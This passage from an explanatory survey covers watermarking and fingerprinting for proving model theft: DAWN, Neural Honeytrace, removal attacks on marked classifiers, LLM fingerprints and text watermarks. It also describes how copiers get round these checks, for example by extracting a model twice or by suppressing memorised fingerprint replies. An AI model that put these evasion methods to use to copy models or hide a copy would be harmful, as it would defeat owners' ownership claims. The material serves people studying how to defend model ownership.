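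Szyller and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using ten altered versions of each of 10,000 pictures. When the alterations were small, more than 85 per cent of the altered versions of marked pictures received the same false answer as the original. This figure counts each version separately. A copier who sends all ten and drops the picture if any of them disagree would probably catch more of the false answers, and would lose only a few per cent of the good ones. The main experiments left out the coarse description and hashed the pictures directly, so they do not cover a copier who sends altered versions.

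The rule depends only on the photograph, so two customers who send the same one get the same answer, true or false, and comparing answers across accounts doesn't help a copier. But different customers generally send different photographs and so get different false answers, which the company records for each account. If a suspect model repeats the false answers given to one account, the company learns that the model is a copy and whose queries trained it.

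### How many matches are enough

To test a suspect model, the verifier sends it the pictures on one account's list and calculates L, the fraction on which the model's label differs from the recorded false answer. The test succeeds if L is less than e, the tolerated error. For a list of n pictures, the number of permitted mistakes is e · n, rounded down, and the binomial formula for trigger sets then gives the probability that an independent model passes by luck. The formula again assumes that such a model guesses evenly among the classes.

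Szyller and colleagues consider a service that recognises the ten handwritten digits and has a million registered customers. Each list has 109 pictures and e is 0.5, so the suspect model must repeat at least 55 of the false answers. A model that guessed would repeat about 11. According to the formula, the probability that it would repeat 55 or more is about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶.

The probability has to be this small because the owner has so many lists to test. When a suspicious service appears, the owner doesn't know which customer trained it and must try every list, and each trial is another chance for an innocent model to match by luck. The probability that at least one of a million lists matches is at most a million times the probability for a single list. Szyller and colleagues want a confidence of 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, so the total must stay below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰. Dividing by a million leaves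 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ for each list, and 109 pictures are enough to meet that limit. By the same formula, an owner with only one list would need 81, so allowing for a million customers adds just 28.

The owner then has to ensure that a copier collects 109 false answers before having enough data for a usable surrogate. Earlier work on extraction had used 25,600 queries for this classifier, so the service has to falsify 109 in 25,600 answers, or 0.426 per cent. A copier who needs fewer queries collects fewer false answers, which makes the watermark smaller.

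The rates for the other classifiers are lower. More classes make a chance match less likely, so a shorter list is enough, and the list is a smaller share of the queries when there are more of them.

| Classifier | Classes | Copier's queries | Pictures on the list | Share of answers falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% |
| Road signs, small network | 43 | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% |
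| CIFAR-10, small network | 10 | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% |
| Road signs, large network | 43 | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 10 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% |

The assumption about guessing is weaker here than for teapots. DAWN shuffles only the highest probabilities, so the false label is often plausible, and when the owner's model has misclassified a hard photograph, the "false" label may be the correct answer. A good independent model would then match it by classifying the photograph correctly. This is unlikely to happen for half of a list, so a tolerated error of 0.5 leaves a wide margin. Szyller and colleagues suggest 0.8 for a model with 256 classes, which leaves a narrower margin because a suspect needs to match only a fifth of the list.

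DAWN also gives false answers to honest customers, because it doesn't try to tell them apart from copiers. Everyone gets them at the same rate, and asking again doesn't help, because the same picture gets the same false answer. For a bird-naming service, one extra mistake in a few hundred answers hardly matters. Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *DynaMarks*, object that deliberate errors can be unacceptable in detecting malware or diagnosing cancer. They also point out that DAWN works only when queries pass through the owner's server, which excludes models that run on a customer's phone.

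Their alternative, DynaMarks, changes the probabilities without changing the top label. When the model is at least 90 per cent sure of a class, DynaMarks moves between 1 and 19 percentage points to another class, which it picks at random using secret weights. The first class still has at least 71 per cent, so accuracy was the same with and without the mark on all three datasets. To test a suspect model, the owner compares its probabilities with those of the marked and unmarked versions of the original, and accuses the suspect if they are closer to the marked version's. The test works only if the suspect returns probabilities, and it has no formula for the risk of a false accusation. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the threshold from their experiments and checked it against one independently trained model per dataset.

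### Registering the lists and going to the judge

The owner must commit to each list before seeing how the suspect answers, as with the trigger sets of Adi and colleagues. In DAWN, the owner publishes a cryptographic hash of the model on a time-stamped public record, such as a blockchain, and then a hash of each account's list, linked to the model. As a customer's queries add to the list, the owner can register newer versions, and a match with any version is enough.

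When the owner suspects a service, they tell the judge where to find it, and hand over the model and the relevant list in confidence. The judge could be a program running in sealed hardware. It then takes five steps:

1. It hashes the list and looks up that hash in the public record.
2. It hashes the owner's model and checks that the list's registration refers to this model.
3. It checks that the owner registered the model before the list.
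4. It sends the pictures on the list to the suspect service and checks that L is less than e.
5. It runs the same pictures through the owner's model and checks that each recorded answer differs from the model's own.

If all five steps succeed, the judge declares the suspect a surrogate; otherwise, the owner has not proved the claim. The accused can contest the verdict by giving the judge their model in confidence. The judge checks that it answers the listed pictures the same way as the public service, then looks for its hash in the record. If the accused registered the model before the owner registered theirs, the judge treats it as an original. Someone who built an independent model later, or never registered it, does not have this defence and must rely on a chance match being unlikely.

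Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership and noted that most, unlike DAWN, do not explicitly require a time stamp. They also found that DAWN's judge checks that the listed answers are false but does not recompute them from the secret key, so a dishonest accuser could choose them freely. Liu and colleagues could still forge claims after adding that check.

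Testing 100,000 lists of 27 pictures on the largest network takes seven hours on a single graphics processor, at about 9 milliseconds per answer. Testing five pictures from each list first, and the full list only if those match, cuts this to an hour and a quarter. Szyller and colleagues assume that the judge pays nothing for the suspect's answers. If the judge had to pay, testing a million full lists would take 27 million queries and cost $13,500 at the 50 cents per thousand that Google once charged.

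The copier might also recognise the test, since it consists of pictures that they once sent to the owner. They could look up each query in a table of the old ones, which takes under 50 milliseconds, and return a different answer when it matches. The judge can defeat an exact lookup by adding noise to the pictures. With moderate noise, all six surrogates in the experiments still repeated more than half of the false answers. To recognise a noisy picture, the copier has to find its nearest match among all the old ones. Comparing a query with 100,000 photographs in turn took more than seven seconds, though an index that groups similar pictures could shorten this considerably. The test assumes that the judge can query the surrogate through a service, because Szyller and colleagues set aside copiers who keep it for private use.

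### What the surrogates retained

Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two extraction attacks. The first, PRADA, is for copiers with few real pictures. In the tests, it started with ten per class for digits and road signs, and a thousand per class for CIFAR-10. The copier trains a surrogate on the service's answers, uses it to generate artificial pictures, sends those to the service, and repeats the cycle several times. In the second attack, KnockOff, the copier sends 100,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which need not relate to the task, and uses the answers to fine-tune a large network that already recognises everyday objects.

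| Attack and classifier | Owner's accuracy | Surrogate without DAWN | Surrogate with DAWN | False answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, digits | 98.7% | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, road signs | 91.5% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| PRADA, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| KnockOff, road signs | 98.4% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| KnockOff, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
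| KnockOff, Caltech-256 | 74.6% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

Every surrogate repeated more than half of the false answers, so none passed as independent. For KnockOff on road signs, an appendix gives 72.5 per cent instead of 100 for the surrogate before any attempt at removal, which is still well above half. The KnockOff results matter most because those surrogates came within seven percentage points of the owner's accuracy. Two of the three PRADA surrogates were poor copies even without DAWN. The one for road signs was wrong four times in ten, so few people would want to sell it.

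In five of the six cases, the false answers hardly affected the surrogate's accuracy. The exception was the digit surrogate, whose accuracy fell from 95 to 78.9 per cent even though the service had falsified fewer than one answer in 200. The network's size alone doesn't account for the drop. When Szyller and colleagues trained a network of the same design on 60,000 real digits with 250 false labels, it reached 97 per cent accuracy and repeated 98 per cent of the false labels, although it needed 100 passes through the data instead of ten. They don't explain the drop, but a false answer may do more damage in PRADA, where the surrogate generates the next round of queries and an early mistake can influence all the later ones.

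They also looked at whether a copier could train a network that learns the task but ignores the exceptions. A very small network failed to learn either. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, worked better. A small CIFAR-10 network trained with it repeated only 25 per cent of 250 false answers and still reached 77 per cent accuracy, two points below the best result without dropout. Szyller and colleagues reply that the owner can still test reliably by raising the tolerated error to 0.8. That is true for a single list, where the formula gives an independent model a chance of about 1.7 in a million of passing the looser test with ten classes and 250 pictures. But an owner who tries a million lists should expect one or two matches by luck.

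Dropout and a similar method did not remove the mark from large networks with spare capacity, trained on road signs and CIFAR-10. A standard method for finding planted examples in training data also failed to pick out the false answers. It found 67 of 250 and would have discarded about a quarter of the good data, which is about as well as discarding pictures at random would do. The false answers form no cluster for the method to find, because each is a separate exception among ordinary pictures of the same kind.

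### What a well-supplied copier can do

Szyller and colleagues report several ways round DAWN, and most of them depend on how many pictures or accounts the copier has.

A copier can spread the queries over many accounts, so that each account's list holds only part of the mark. To reach the same confidence for every account, the owner has to multiply the share of falsified answers by the number of accounts. With 35 accounts, that would mean falsifying less than 1 per cent of answers for the Caltech-256 classifier, but about 15 per cent for the digit classifier, which no customer would put up with. Szyller and colleagues expect a few tens of colluders at most, and suggest that owners ask for a verified phone number or credit card. Anthropic has since described copying through hundreds of coordinated accounts. An owner who can work out which accounts belong together could pool their lists, but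 DAWN doesn't identify linked accounts.

A copier can also throw data away. Nobody can tell the false answers from the others, but discarding 60 per cent of everything also removes about 60 per cent of the mark, and the test then fails. Szyller and colleagues accept that this works but don't consider it realistic, since copiers are short of relevant data and want to make few queries. That is true of someone copying a classifier of medical scans, but it is less convincing for the bird company, because bird photographs are easy to find and queries are cheap. It is also hard to reconcile with the KnockOff results, where the copier did well with photographs that had little to do with the task.

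The most effective way to remove the mark is to extract the model twice. The copier trains one surrogate on the owner's answers, uses it to label a fresh set of pictures, and trains a second surrogate on those. The first surrogate memorised false answers to particular pictures, but none of these are in the new set, and it labels other pictures as accurately as it can. The mark therefore disappears for the same reason that a teapot trigger does not survive extraction. After a second KnockOff round with 100,000 new photographs, the surrogates repeated between 10 and 18 per cent of the false answers. The road-sign and Caltech-256 models lost about one point of accuracy or less, and the CIFAR-10 model lost 3.6. Fine-tuning the first surrogate on its own answers to new photographs had much the same effect. Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN cannot protect a model from a copier with unlimited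 access to natural data. With PRADA's small supply of real pictures, the second surrogate also lost the mark, but its accuracy was too low to be useful, at 49 per cent on digits and 30 per cent on road signs.

Whether fine-tuning defeats the watermark depends partly on the tolerated error. After fine-tuning, the Caltech-256 surrogate still repeated 22.6 per cent of the false answers, far more than the 0.4 per cent expected from guessing among 256 classes. This fails a test that requires half, but would pass with the tolerated error of 0.8 that Szyller and colleagues suggest for such models. The owner of a model with many classes could therefore catch some of these copies by choosing a looser rule in advance and registering longer lists of false answers.

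Pruning weakened the mark in at least one surrogate without ruining the model. Szyller and colleagues conclude that pruning removes the mark only by ruining the model, and this was true of most of their surrogates. But when they set half the weights of the large road-sign surrogate to zero, the share of false answers it repeated fell from 72.5 to 33.3 per cent, while it still classified 97.4 per cent of signs correctly. A copier would have had to find that setting by luck, because they can't tell when the mark has gone without the owner's list.

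### Planting a pattern instead of a list

Neural Honeytrace also changes the service's answers without retraining the owner's model, but it plants a general pattern, whereas DAWN plants separate exceptions. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of why entangled watermarks reach surrogates even though the copier never sends a stamped picture. Its explanation is that a marked model gives the target class slightly more probability whenever a picture resembles the stamped ones. The surrogate learns this relation from ordinary pictures and applies it in full when given a stamped picture.

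If that is right, the owner can add the relation to the answers instead of training it into the model. For each query, Neural Honeytrace compares the features that the owner's network computes for the picture with those of a set of trigger pictures. The more similar they are, the more it shifts the answer towards the target class.

This works when the service returns probabilities, but many services return only a label. A choice among ten labels carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In one example, Xu and colleagues estimate that the similarity score needs about 5 bits, which is too many for one answer even before counting the label that the customer paid for. Neural Honeytrace therefore replaces some labels with the target class, more often for pictures that resemble the trigger. No single answer reveals the score, but the surrogate can learn it from how often the target class appears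 over many queries.

Neural Honeytrace's watermark survived better than DAWN's when the copier sent three altered versions of each picture and averaged the answers. DAWN's coarse description of each picture is meant to counter this kind of probing. On Caltech-256, the copied models gave DAWN's false answers less than 1 per cent of the time, but gave Neural Honeytrace's target label to 33 per cent of pictures carrying its trigger pattern. The comparison is rough, because DAWN's figures depend on an assumption that copiers send a large share of all queries.

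Neural Honeytrace also alters the answers more than DAWN does. When the copier queried a CIFAR-100 classifier with photographs from another collection, the surrogate reached 47 per cent accuracy, against 65 per cent under DAWN, although the owner's accuracy on CIFAR-100 itself was similar under both. This helps the owner against copiers, but an honest customer with unusual pictures would presumably get worse answers too. When the copier had the classifier's own training pictures, the surrogate reached 67 per cent accuracy, and the mark's success rate fell from 52 to 27 per cent.

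To work out how many queries a verifier needs, Xu and colleagues use the formula

N = 2(Z_{α/2} + Z_β)² / d²

Here d is the mark's success rate, the share of triggered pictures that the surrogate gives the target label. The two Z values come from the normal curve and depend on the error rates that the verifier tolerates. If the verifier tolerates one false accusation in 10,000 tests and one missed copy in 100, the formula becomes about 77.3/d². A success rate of 10 per cent then requires 7,730 queries, and halving the rate quadruples the number of queries.

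The paper's headline claim is that Neural Honeytrace reduces the number of queries needed in the worst case from 193,252 to 1,857. The first figure is for MEA-Defender, a rival scheme that requires retraining, whose success rate fell to 2 per cent under one attack on CIFAR-100. The second is based on Neural Honeytrace's lowest success rate on Caltech-256, 20.4 per cent. Comparing the two schemes' worst cases on the same dataset gives a reduction by a factor of about 6 on Caltech-256 and about 220 on CIFAR-100, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the dataset. The paper's introduction gives a different pair of figures, 12,000 and 200.

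DAWN needs at most 109 queries to test each list in its designers' examples, and it allows far fewer than one false accusation in 10,000. But the verifier may have to test a million lists. Neural Honeytrace can use a single trigger for all customers, so one test of 1,857 queries is enough, though a match would not identify the account that collected the answers.

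## Removal attacks on marked models

A copier who suspects a watermark can act against it at any point between the first query and the day the copy goes on sale. They can choose queries that avoid the watermark, clean the answers before training on them, train the surrogate so that it doesn't memorise odd examples, or alter the surrogate afterwards. Someone who has taken the owner's weights can alter those too, or leave them unchanged and tamper with the answers that customers receive. An attack is worthwhile only if the copy stays useful, and every attack requires more data or computing, or reduces accuracy.

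### How the attacks work

A copier who queries the model with ordinary bird photographs will avoid a trigger set of teapots without trying. Entangled watermarks and DAWN make the mark harder to avoid, because the model's answers to ordinary photographs also carry some of it. The copier can try using fewer queries, but the surrogate will be less accurate unless they choose the photographs well.

Filtering works only if a false answer differs from the answers to similar pictures. In their survey *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) designed such a filter against DAWN. The copier sends several cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averages the answers, so one false answer among several true ones has little effect. This multiplies the number of queries. It also does little against a mark in the owner's model itself, because that model answers ordinary pictures consistently, so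 averaging removes nothing.

Training methods can discourage memorisation. With label smoothing, the copier replaces the label "wren" with a mixture that is mostly wren but gives every species a small share. For K species and a mixing weight a, the target for wren becomes 1 − a + a/K, and the target for each other species becomes a/K. The network no longer has to become certain about any single example, so isolated exceptions influence it less. Dropout, which Szyller and colleagues tried against DAWN, is meant to have a similar effect. Such methods need little extra computing, but they may also stop the network from learning true exceptions, such as a bird with rare plumage.

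Altering a trained model requires its weights, which every copier has. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures may erase the mark. Some forms of pruning remove the neurons that ordinary pictures seldom activate, since these may serve only the mark. Both methods take little compute, but they work poorly when the mark and the task share neurons. A copier can also extract a second model from the copy, as Szyller and colleagues did to defeat DAWN. This requires new pictures and another training run, but no more queries to the owner's model.

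### Eleven schemes against 29 attacks

Designers of early watermarks usually tested them against a few attacks of their own choosing. Lukas and colleagues tested 11 schemes against 29 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The schemes included Uchida's string of bits, Adi's trigger set, Jia's entangled watermarks and DAWN.

An attack succeeded if it pushed the mark below the detection threshold and reduced the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points. To set the thresholds, Lukas and colleagues measured how strongly unmarked models seemed to carry randomly generated marks, using 30 models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, and accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. This tolerance for false alarms favored the owner in these tests, since a stricter threshold would have made the marks easier to remove. The owner and the attacker could each choose among several settings, and a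 scheme counted as robust only if the owner had a setting that no attack could defeat.

None of the eleven marks was robust. On CIFAR-10, the copier could remove any of them and lose less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing Jia's mark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. No single attack removed every mark on both datasets, but combining transfer learning with label smoothing did. Transfer learning starts the surrogate from a network already trained on other pictures. According to the paper's text, transfer learning alone removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but in its results table DAWN survived.

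Jia's mark survived when the copier trained a surrogate of the same design from random weights, but not when the copier used transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark is in the network's low-level features, such as its detectors for edges and textures. A surrogate that starts with such features from earlier training doesn't need to learn the owner's.

The computing cost very little. A rented graphics processor cost 43 cents an hour, so training an ImageNet classifier from scratch cost $43 for about 100 hours, and transfer learning cost about $10 for 23 hours. Data was a bigger obstacle. A successful extraction needed at least 500,000 pictures on ImageNet, while on CIFAR-10 it needed about 5,000 with transfer learning and 20,000 without. The copier didn't have to label these pictures, but they had to be of the same kind as the owner's. When the copier trained from scratch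 on photographs from an unrelated collection, almost all the marks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet surrogates were too inaccurate to count as successful extractions.

### Features learned without the owner's labels

If borrowed low-level features weaken a mark, a copier might weaken it further by borrowing nearly everything except the labels. Luan, Tan and colleagues take this approach in *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference.

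In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled pictures. Luan and colleagues mainly use a version that makes two altered copies of each photograph, such as one cropped and one recoloured, and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and different photographs dissimilar ones. The trained network, called an encoder, tends to give similar features to pictures of similar things.

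The copier then uses the encoder to decide which pictures to send. Two photographs of a dunnock on the same branch would probably get the same answer, so sending both wastes a query. Luan and colleagues look for a set of p pictures that are as spread out as possible, meaning one that maximises

g = the sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ over all pairs of chosen pictures

where hᵢ is the list of features that the encoder computes for picture i. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections, so they use an approximation, which they prove reaches at least half the best possible total. The copier sends the chosen pictures to the service, receives one label for each, and trains a classifier on top of the encoder.

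The owner's mark is a false association between a kind of picture and a label, such as stamped wrens labelled as herons. The encoder learned its features without the owner's labels, so those features don't connect stamped wrens with herons, and a classifier trained on a small set of ordinary queries is unlikely to learn the connection.

On CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries produced a surrogate with 85 per cent accuracy, against 87 for the owner's model. The surrogate gave the secret answer to fewer than 10 per cent of the trigger pictures. Rival extraction methods produced surrogates that were more than 15 points less accurate and retained about 30 per cent of the mark. Luan and colleagues trained the encoder on ImageNet pictures, which took about 18 hours on one processor. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 pictures instead, 500 queries gave 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent with the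 ImageNet encoder. A copier with many unlabelled pictures of the right kind therefore needs very few queries to the owner's model.

They also compared their method with ordinary retraining when the copier sends the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives the percentage of trigger pictures that received the secret answer.

| Watermark | Owner's model | Independent models | Surrogate, ordinary retraining | Surrogate, self-supervised |
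|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | 100 | 0.6 | 57.6 | 5.4 |
| MEA-Defender | 100 | 1.4 | 45.4 | 2.3 |
| MAT | 100 | 45.4 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Entangled (Jia) | 26.9 | 0.5 | 36.1 | 5.5 |

The results for the margin-based mark and MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine two pictures, are the most informative. The self-supervised surrogates were slightly more accurate than the owner's models and carried about as little of the MEA-Defender mark as an independent model. A trace of the margin-based mark may have remained. MAT is a poor test because independent models gave the secret answer almost half the time. The entangled mark is also a poor test because the owner's model hardly carried it.

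Luan and colleagues credit the loss of the mark partly to their choice of queries, but their experiments don't support this. When they removed parts of the query selection procedure, the surrogates still gave the secret answer about 8 per cent of the time. The rate rose only when they removed the self-supervised features, so it is these features that eliminate the mark, while spreading out the queries makes copying more efficient.

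### Marking a whole class

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, consider a copier who extracts a surrogate model and then tries to remove its watermark. None of the eight earlier removal methods they tested worked against every watermark. They argue that this made entangled watermarks look safer than they were, and they designed an attack that exploits a weakness these watermarks share.

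A model with Jia's mark has to separate ordinary pictures of wrens from nearly identical ones that carry the stamp. A copier who doesn't know the stamp can therefore still guess roughly where such boundaries lie, because they must be close to ordinary pictures. The attack by Xiao and colleagues disturbs the model's answers throughout these regions without trying to find the mark. It also weakens the connection between the last layer and the features below it. For CIFAR-10, the attack needs 2,500 labelled pictures, or 5 per cent of the training data.

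Before the attack, surrogates output the secret answer for 99.7 per cent of the pictures with Jia's mark. Afterwards the rate was 5.9 per cent, lower than the 17.5 per cent for models that had never carried the mark. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. For MEA-Defender, the rate fell from 99.2 to 4.8 per cent and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Published figures for Jia's scheme on CIFAR-10 vary widely. Jia and colleagues found 18.7 per cent of the mark in their surrogates, and Xiao and colleagues found 99.7 per cent, while Luan and colleagues could embed only 26.9 per cent in the owner's model. The three groups used different networks and settings, so a survival rate reflects the particular implementation as much as the scheme.

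As a fix, Xiao and colleagues propose building the watermark from a whole class of pictures that don't resemble the model's ordinary ones. The bird company could collect photographs of tractors, clocks and staplers and label them all "heron". Unlike the pictures in Adi's trigger set, these share a label, so the model can learn them as a group. For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used just 150 pictures from ten unrelated classes.

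A surrogate would not inherit such a group reliably without further work, so they fine-tune the owner's model with the loss

L = L_Cri − λ₁ · L_RepS + λ₂ · L_CD²

L_Cri keeps the model's answers correct on both ordinary and marked pictures. L_RepS measures how closely the average features of the marked pictures align with those of ordinary pictures, summed over several layers. Training increases this alignment, which serves the same purpose as Jia's entanglement. L_CD² measures how far apart the marked pictures lie along the directions in which extraction tends to distort the features. Reducing this spread keeps them together, so an attack that moves the tractors will probably move the clocks and staplers too.

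After an attack, the model may give many of the marked pictures the same new label, say "gull" instead of "heron". The verifier therefore measures the share of marked pictures that receive either label. Xiao and colleagues argue that the owner can predict the second label from how the model arranges its classes. The owner would have to commit to that prediction before the test, because choosing the most common second label afterward would raise an innocent model's score too.

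Results in the table are percentages, and the ranges cover two extraction methods. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into twenty, and DBPedia is a set of short texts.

| Data | Owner's accuracy, unmarked | Owner's accuracy, marked | Independent models, either label | Attacked surrogates, either label | Attacked surrogates, planted label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 12.0 | 74.7–79.3 | 65.6 |
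| CIFAR-20 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 6.7 | 64.7–70.7 | 56.0 |
| Imagenette | 88.1 | 85.4 | 11.4 | 73.3–76.7 | 61.3 |
| DBPedia | 98.2 | 98.0 | 15.4 | 80.6–88.7 | 73.5 |
| Speech Commands | 97.4 | 97.0 | 8.7 | 79.4–82.1 | 70.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a survival rate of at least 70.15 per cent, but one of the CIFAR-20 surrogates fell below that. Even so, the lowest rate is almost ten times the rate for independent models, and an owner could easily detect the mark.

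These results are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has tried. The new attack targets boundaries between ordinary pictures and altered versions of them. A class-feature watermark doesn't use such altered versions, so one would expect it to survive. On CIFAR-10 it also survived nine other removal methods, with at least 72 per cent of marked pictures still receiving one of the two labels. But Xiao and colleagues did not design an attack against marked classes or test a copier who takes features from a self-supervised encoder.

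Their theorems don't fill this gap. The most relevant one covers a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, and states that

‖φ(X_w) φ(X)ᵀ‖₂ ≥ N_w · N · RE

RE is a measure of entanglement, and N_w and N are the numbers of marked and ordinary examples. The left side measures how strongly the model's responses to marked and ordinary examples depend on the same weights. Earlier work had linked this quantity to resistance to removal, but the theorem does not show that any attack must fail. In this field's papers, "resilient" or "unremovable" generally means that the watermark survived the attacks tested.

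A mark tied to the task is hard to remove without harming the model, because an attack that disturbs the mark also disturbs features that the task needs. For the same reason, planting the mark can damage the owner's model. On CIFAR-10, a marked class without entanglement left the owner with 93.7 per cent accuracy, but surrogates gave the planted label to only 57 per cent of the marked pictures, even before any removal attempt. Adding Jia's entanglement loss raised this to 73 per cent but lowered the owner's accuracy to 90.1 per cent. With the alignment loss of Xiao and colleagues instead, surrogates gave the planted label 92 per cent of the time and the owner kept 93.3 per cent accuracy. Better design can therefore reduce the harm considerably, though the finished scheme still lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on Imagenette's larger photographs. MEA-Defender, whose mark also passed to surrogates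 almost intact, lowered the owner's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6 to 85.9 per cent.

### Language models that hide the planted answer

The secret prompts and responses that owners plant in language models have little to do with the models' ordinary work. Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested how well ten schemes for recognising language models withstand a determined copier in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025). One of the schemes came from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which had the same lead author.

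Nasery and colleagues considered a copier who has a direct copy of the weights and sells access to the model. The copier knows how the scheme works but not which secret prompts the owner planted, and has no other model of equal quality. The mark can stay in the weights as long as customers, including any verifier among them, don't see it. Nasery and colleagues measured the share of secret prompts on which verification failed and how far the service's scores fell on four standard tests.

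Memorised responses are easy to spot for anyone who can see the model's probabilities. A model usually spreads probability across several possible first words, but after a secret prompt it gives almost all of it to the planted word. The copier's service can detect this and suppress the most probable words. If the verifier looks for the planted word anywhere in the answer instead of only at the start, the service has to keep suppressing words for longer, which does more harm to ordinary answers. Even then, with 16 prompt-response pairs planted by the method from *Scalable Fingerprinting*, the copier evaded every test and lost less than 5 per cent of the model's usefulness.

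Three of the ten schemes use near-gibberish strings as prompts. A small language model can recognise these by how improbable they are, and the service can refuse to answer them. This filtering had almost no effect on ordinary customers.

Training the model less firmly on the planted responses would make them harder to spot, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase them more easily. An owner who relies on memorised pairs has to accept one of these weaknesses. Nasery and colleagues recommend prompts that look like normal questions, responses that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, and tests that don't require the model to repeat an exact phrase.

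According to the paper's abstract, the attacks completely bypassed all ten schemes, but its summary of results gives 100 per cent for eight of them, 94 per cent for one and 65 per cent for another. These figures are the share of secret prompts that the attacks evaded, and a copier who evades most of the prompts may still get caught. The scheme with 94 per cent plants invented facts, such as the name of the hero of a nonexistent novel. When the verifier asked each question in four different ways, one of the attacked models still gave the planted name for about 30 per cent of the facts. With 16 facts that is about five matches, and nothing would lead an independent model to produce even one of the names.

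The scheme with 65 per cent doesn't use fixed responses. The owner trains the model to write with a text watermark whenever it covers a chosen subject, such as medicine, so the copier has no single word to suppress. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which introduced the scheme, reports that it survived every test, including fine-tuning and deliberate paraphrasing. Nasery and colleagues found a weakness that those tests had not revealed. The watermark leaked into other subjects, where about 35 per cent of the texts they generated carried a detectable trace. The copier could use such texts to estimate which words the watermark favors and then bias the model against them.

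After this attack, 35 per cent of the medical answers still showed the watermark at a p-value below 0.01, compared with the 1 per cent that should be expected from an independent model. The attack also made the model about 8 per cent less useful. If the verifier asks ten questions and requires three positive results, and the results are independent of one another, the verifier would catch the attacked copy about three times in four and wrongly accuse an innocent model about once in 9,000 tests. Asking more questions would improve the owner's chances. The copier could respond by refusing all medical questions, but would then lose the customers who ask them.

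## Text watermarks inherited by language models trained on the text

A copier who distils a language model may never send one of the owner's secret prompts, but must collect the model's text, which carries any text watermark. Researchers designed these watermarks to identify machine-written essays and articles, and later found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias in word choice. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student.

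### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that most later studies start from. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. The watermark adds three steps before the conversion:

1. A hash function combines the secret key with the previous token to produce a random seed.
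2. The seed determines a random division of the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.

Adding δ to a green token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. Suppose a model describing a bird is equally likely to write "pale" or "light" next. If "pale" is green and "light" is red, the probability of "pale" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. But if the model is 99 per cent sure that "Obama" comes after "Barack", and "Obama" is red, its probability falls to 93 per cent at worst. The watermark mainly affects words for which the model had likely alternatives, so it is weak in text that leaves little choice, such as computer code.

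Anyone with the key can check a text without using the model. They work out the green list at each position and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing about the lists should choose a green token about a fraction γ of the time. If G of T tokens are green, the excess, measured in standard deviations, is

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z is above 4, which happens by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts. Even a short text can pass this threshold. One of their marked passages had 36 tokens, and 28 of them were green, when about nine would be expected by chance with γ at 0.25.

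The formula treats each token as an independent coin toss, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article that repeats the name 40 times gets 40 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

The seed can depend on several preceding tokens instead of one, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. These tokens are the watermark's window, and the window's length strongly affects whether a student model inherits the watermark.

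### SynthID-Text

A green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes only how the program draws the next token, using a method called tournament sampling (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

In the simplest tournament, the program draws two candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities. The seed gives every token a random 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher number wins. A coin toss settles ties. In the example of "pale" and "light", each token has a probability of one half. If "pale" has a 1 and "light" has a 0, "pale" wins unless both candidates are "light", so the probability of "pale" rises to three quarters, and it falls to one quarter if the numbers are reversed. Averaged over all possible seeds, "pale" still has a probability of one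 half.

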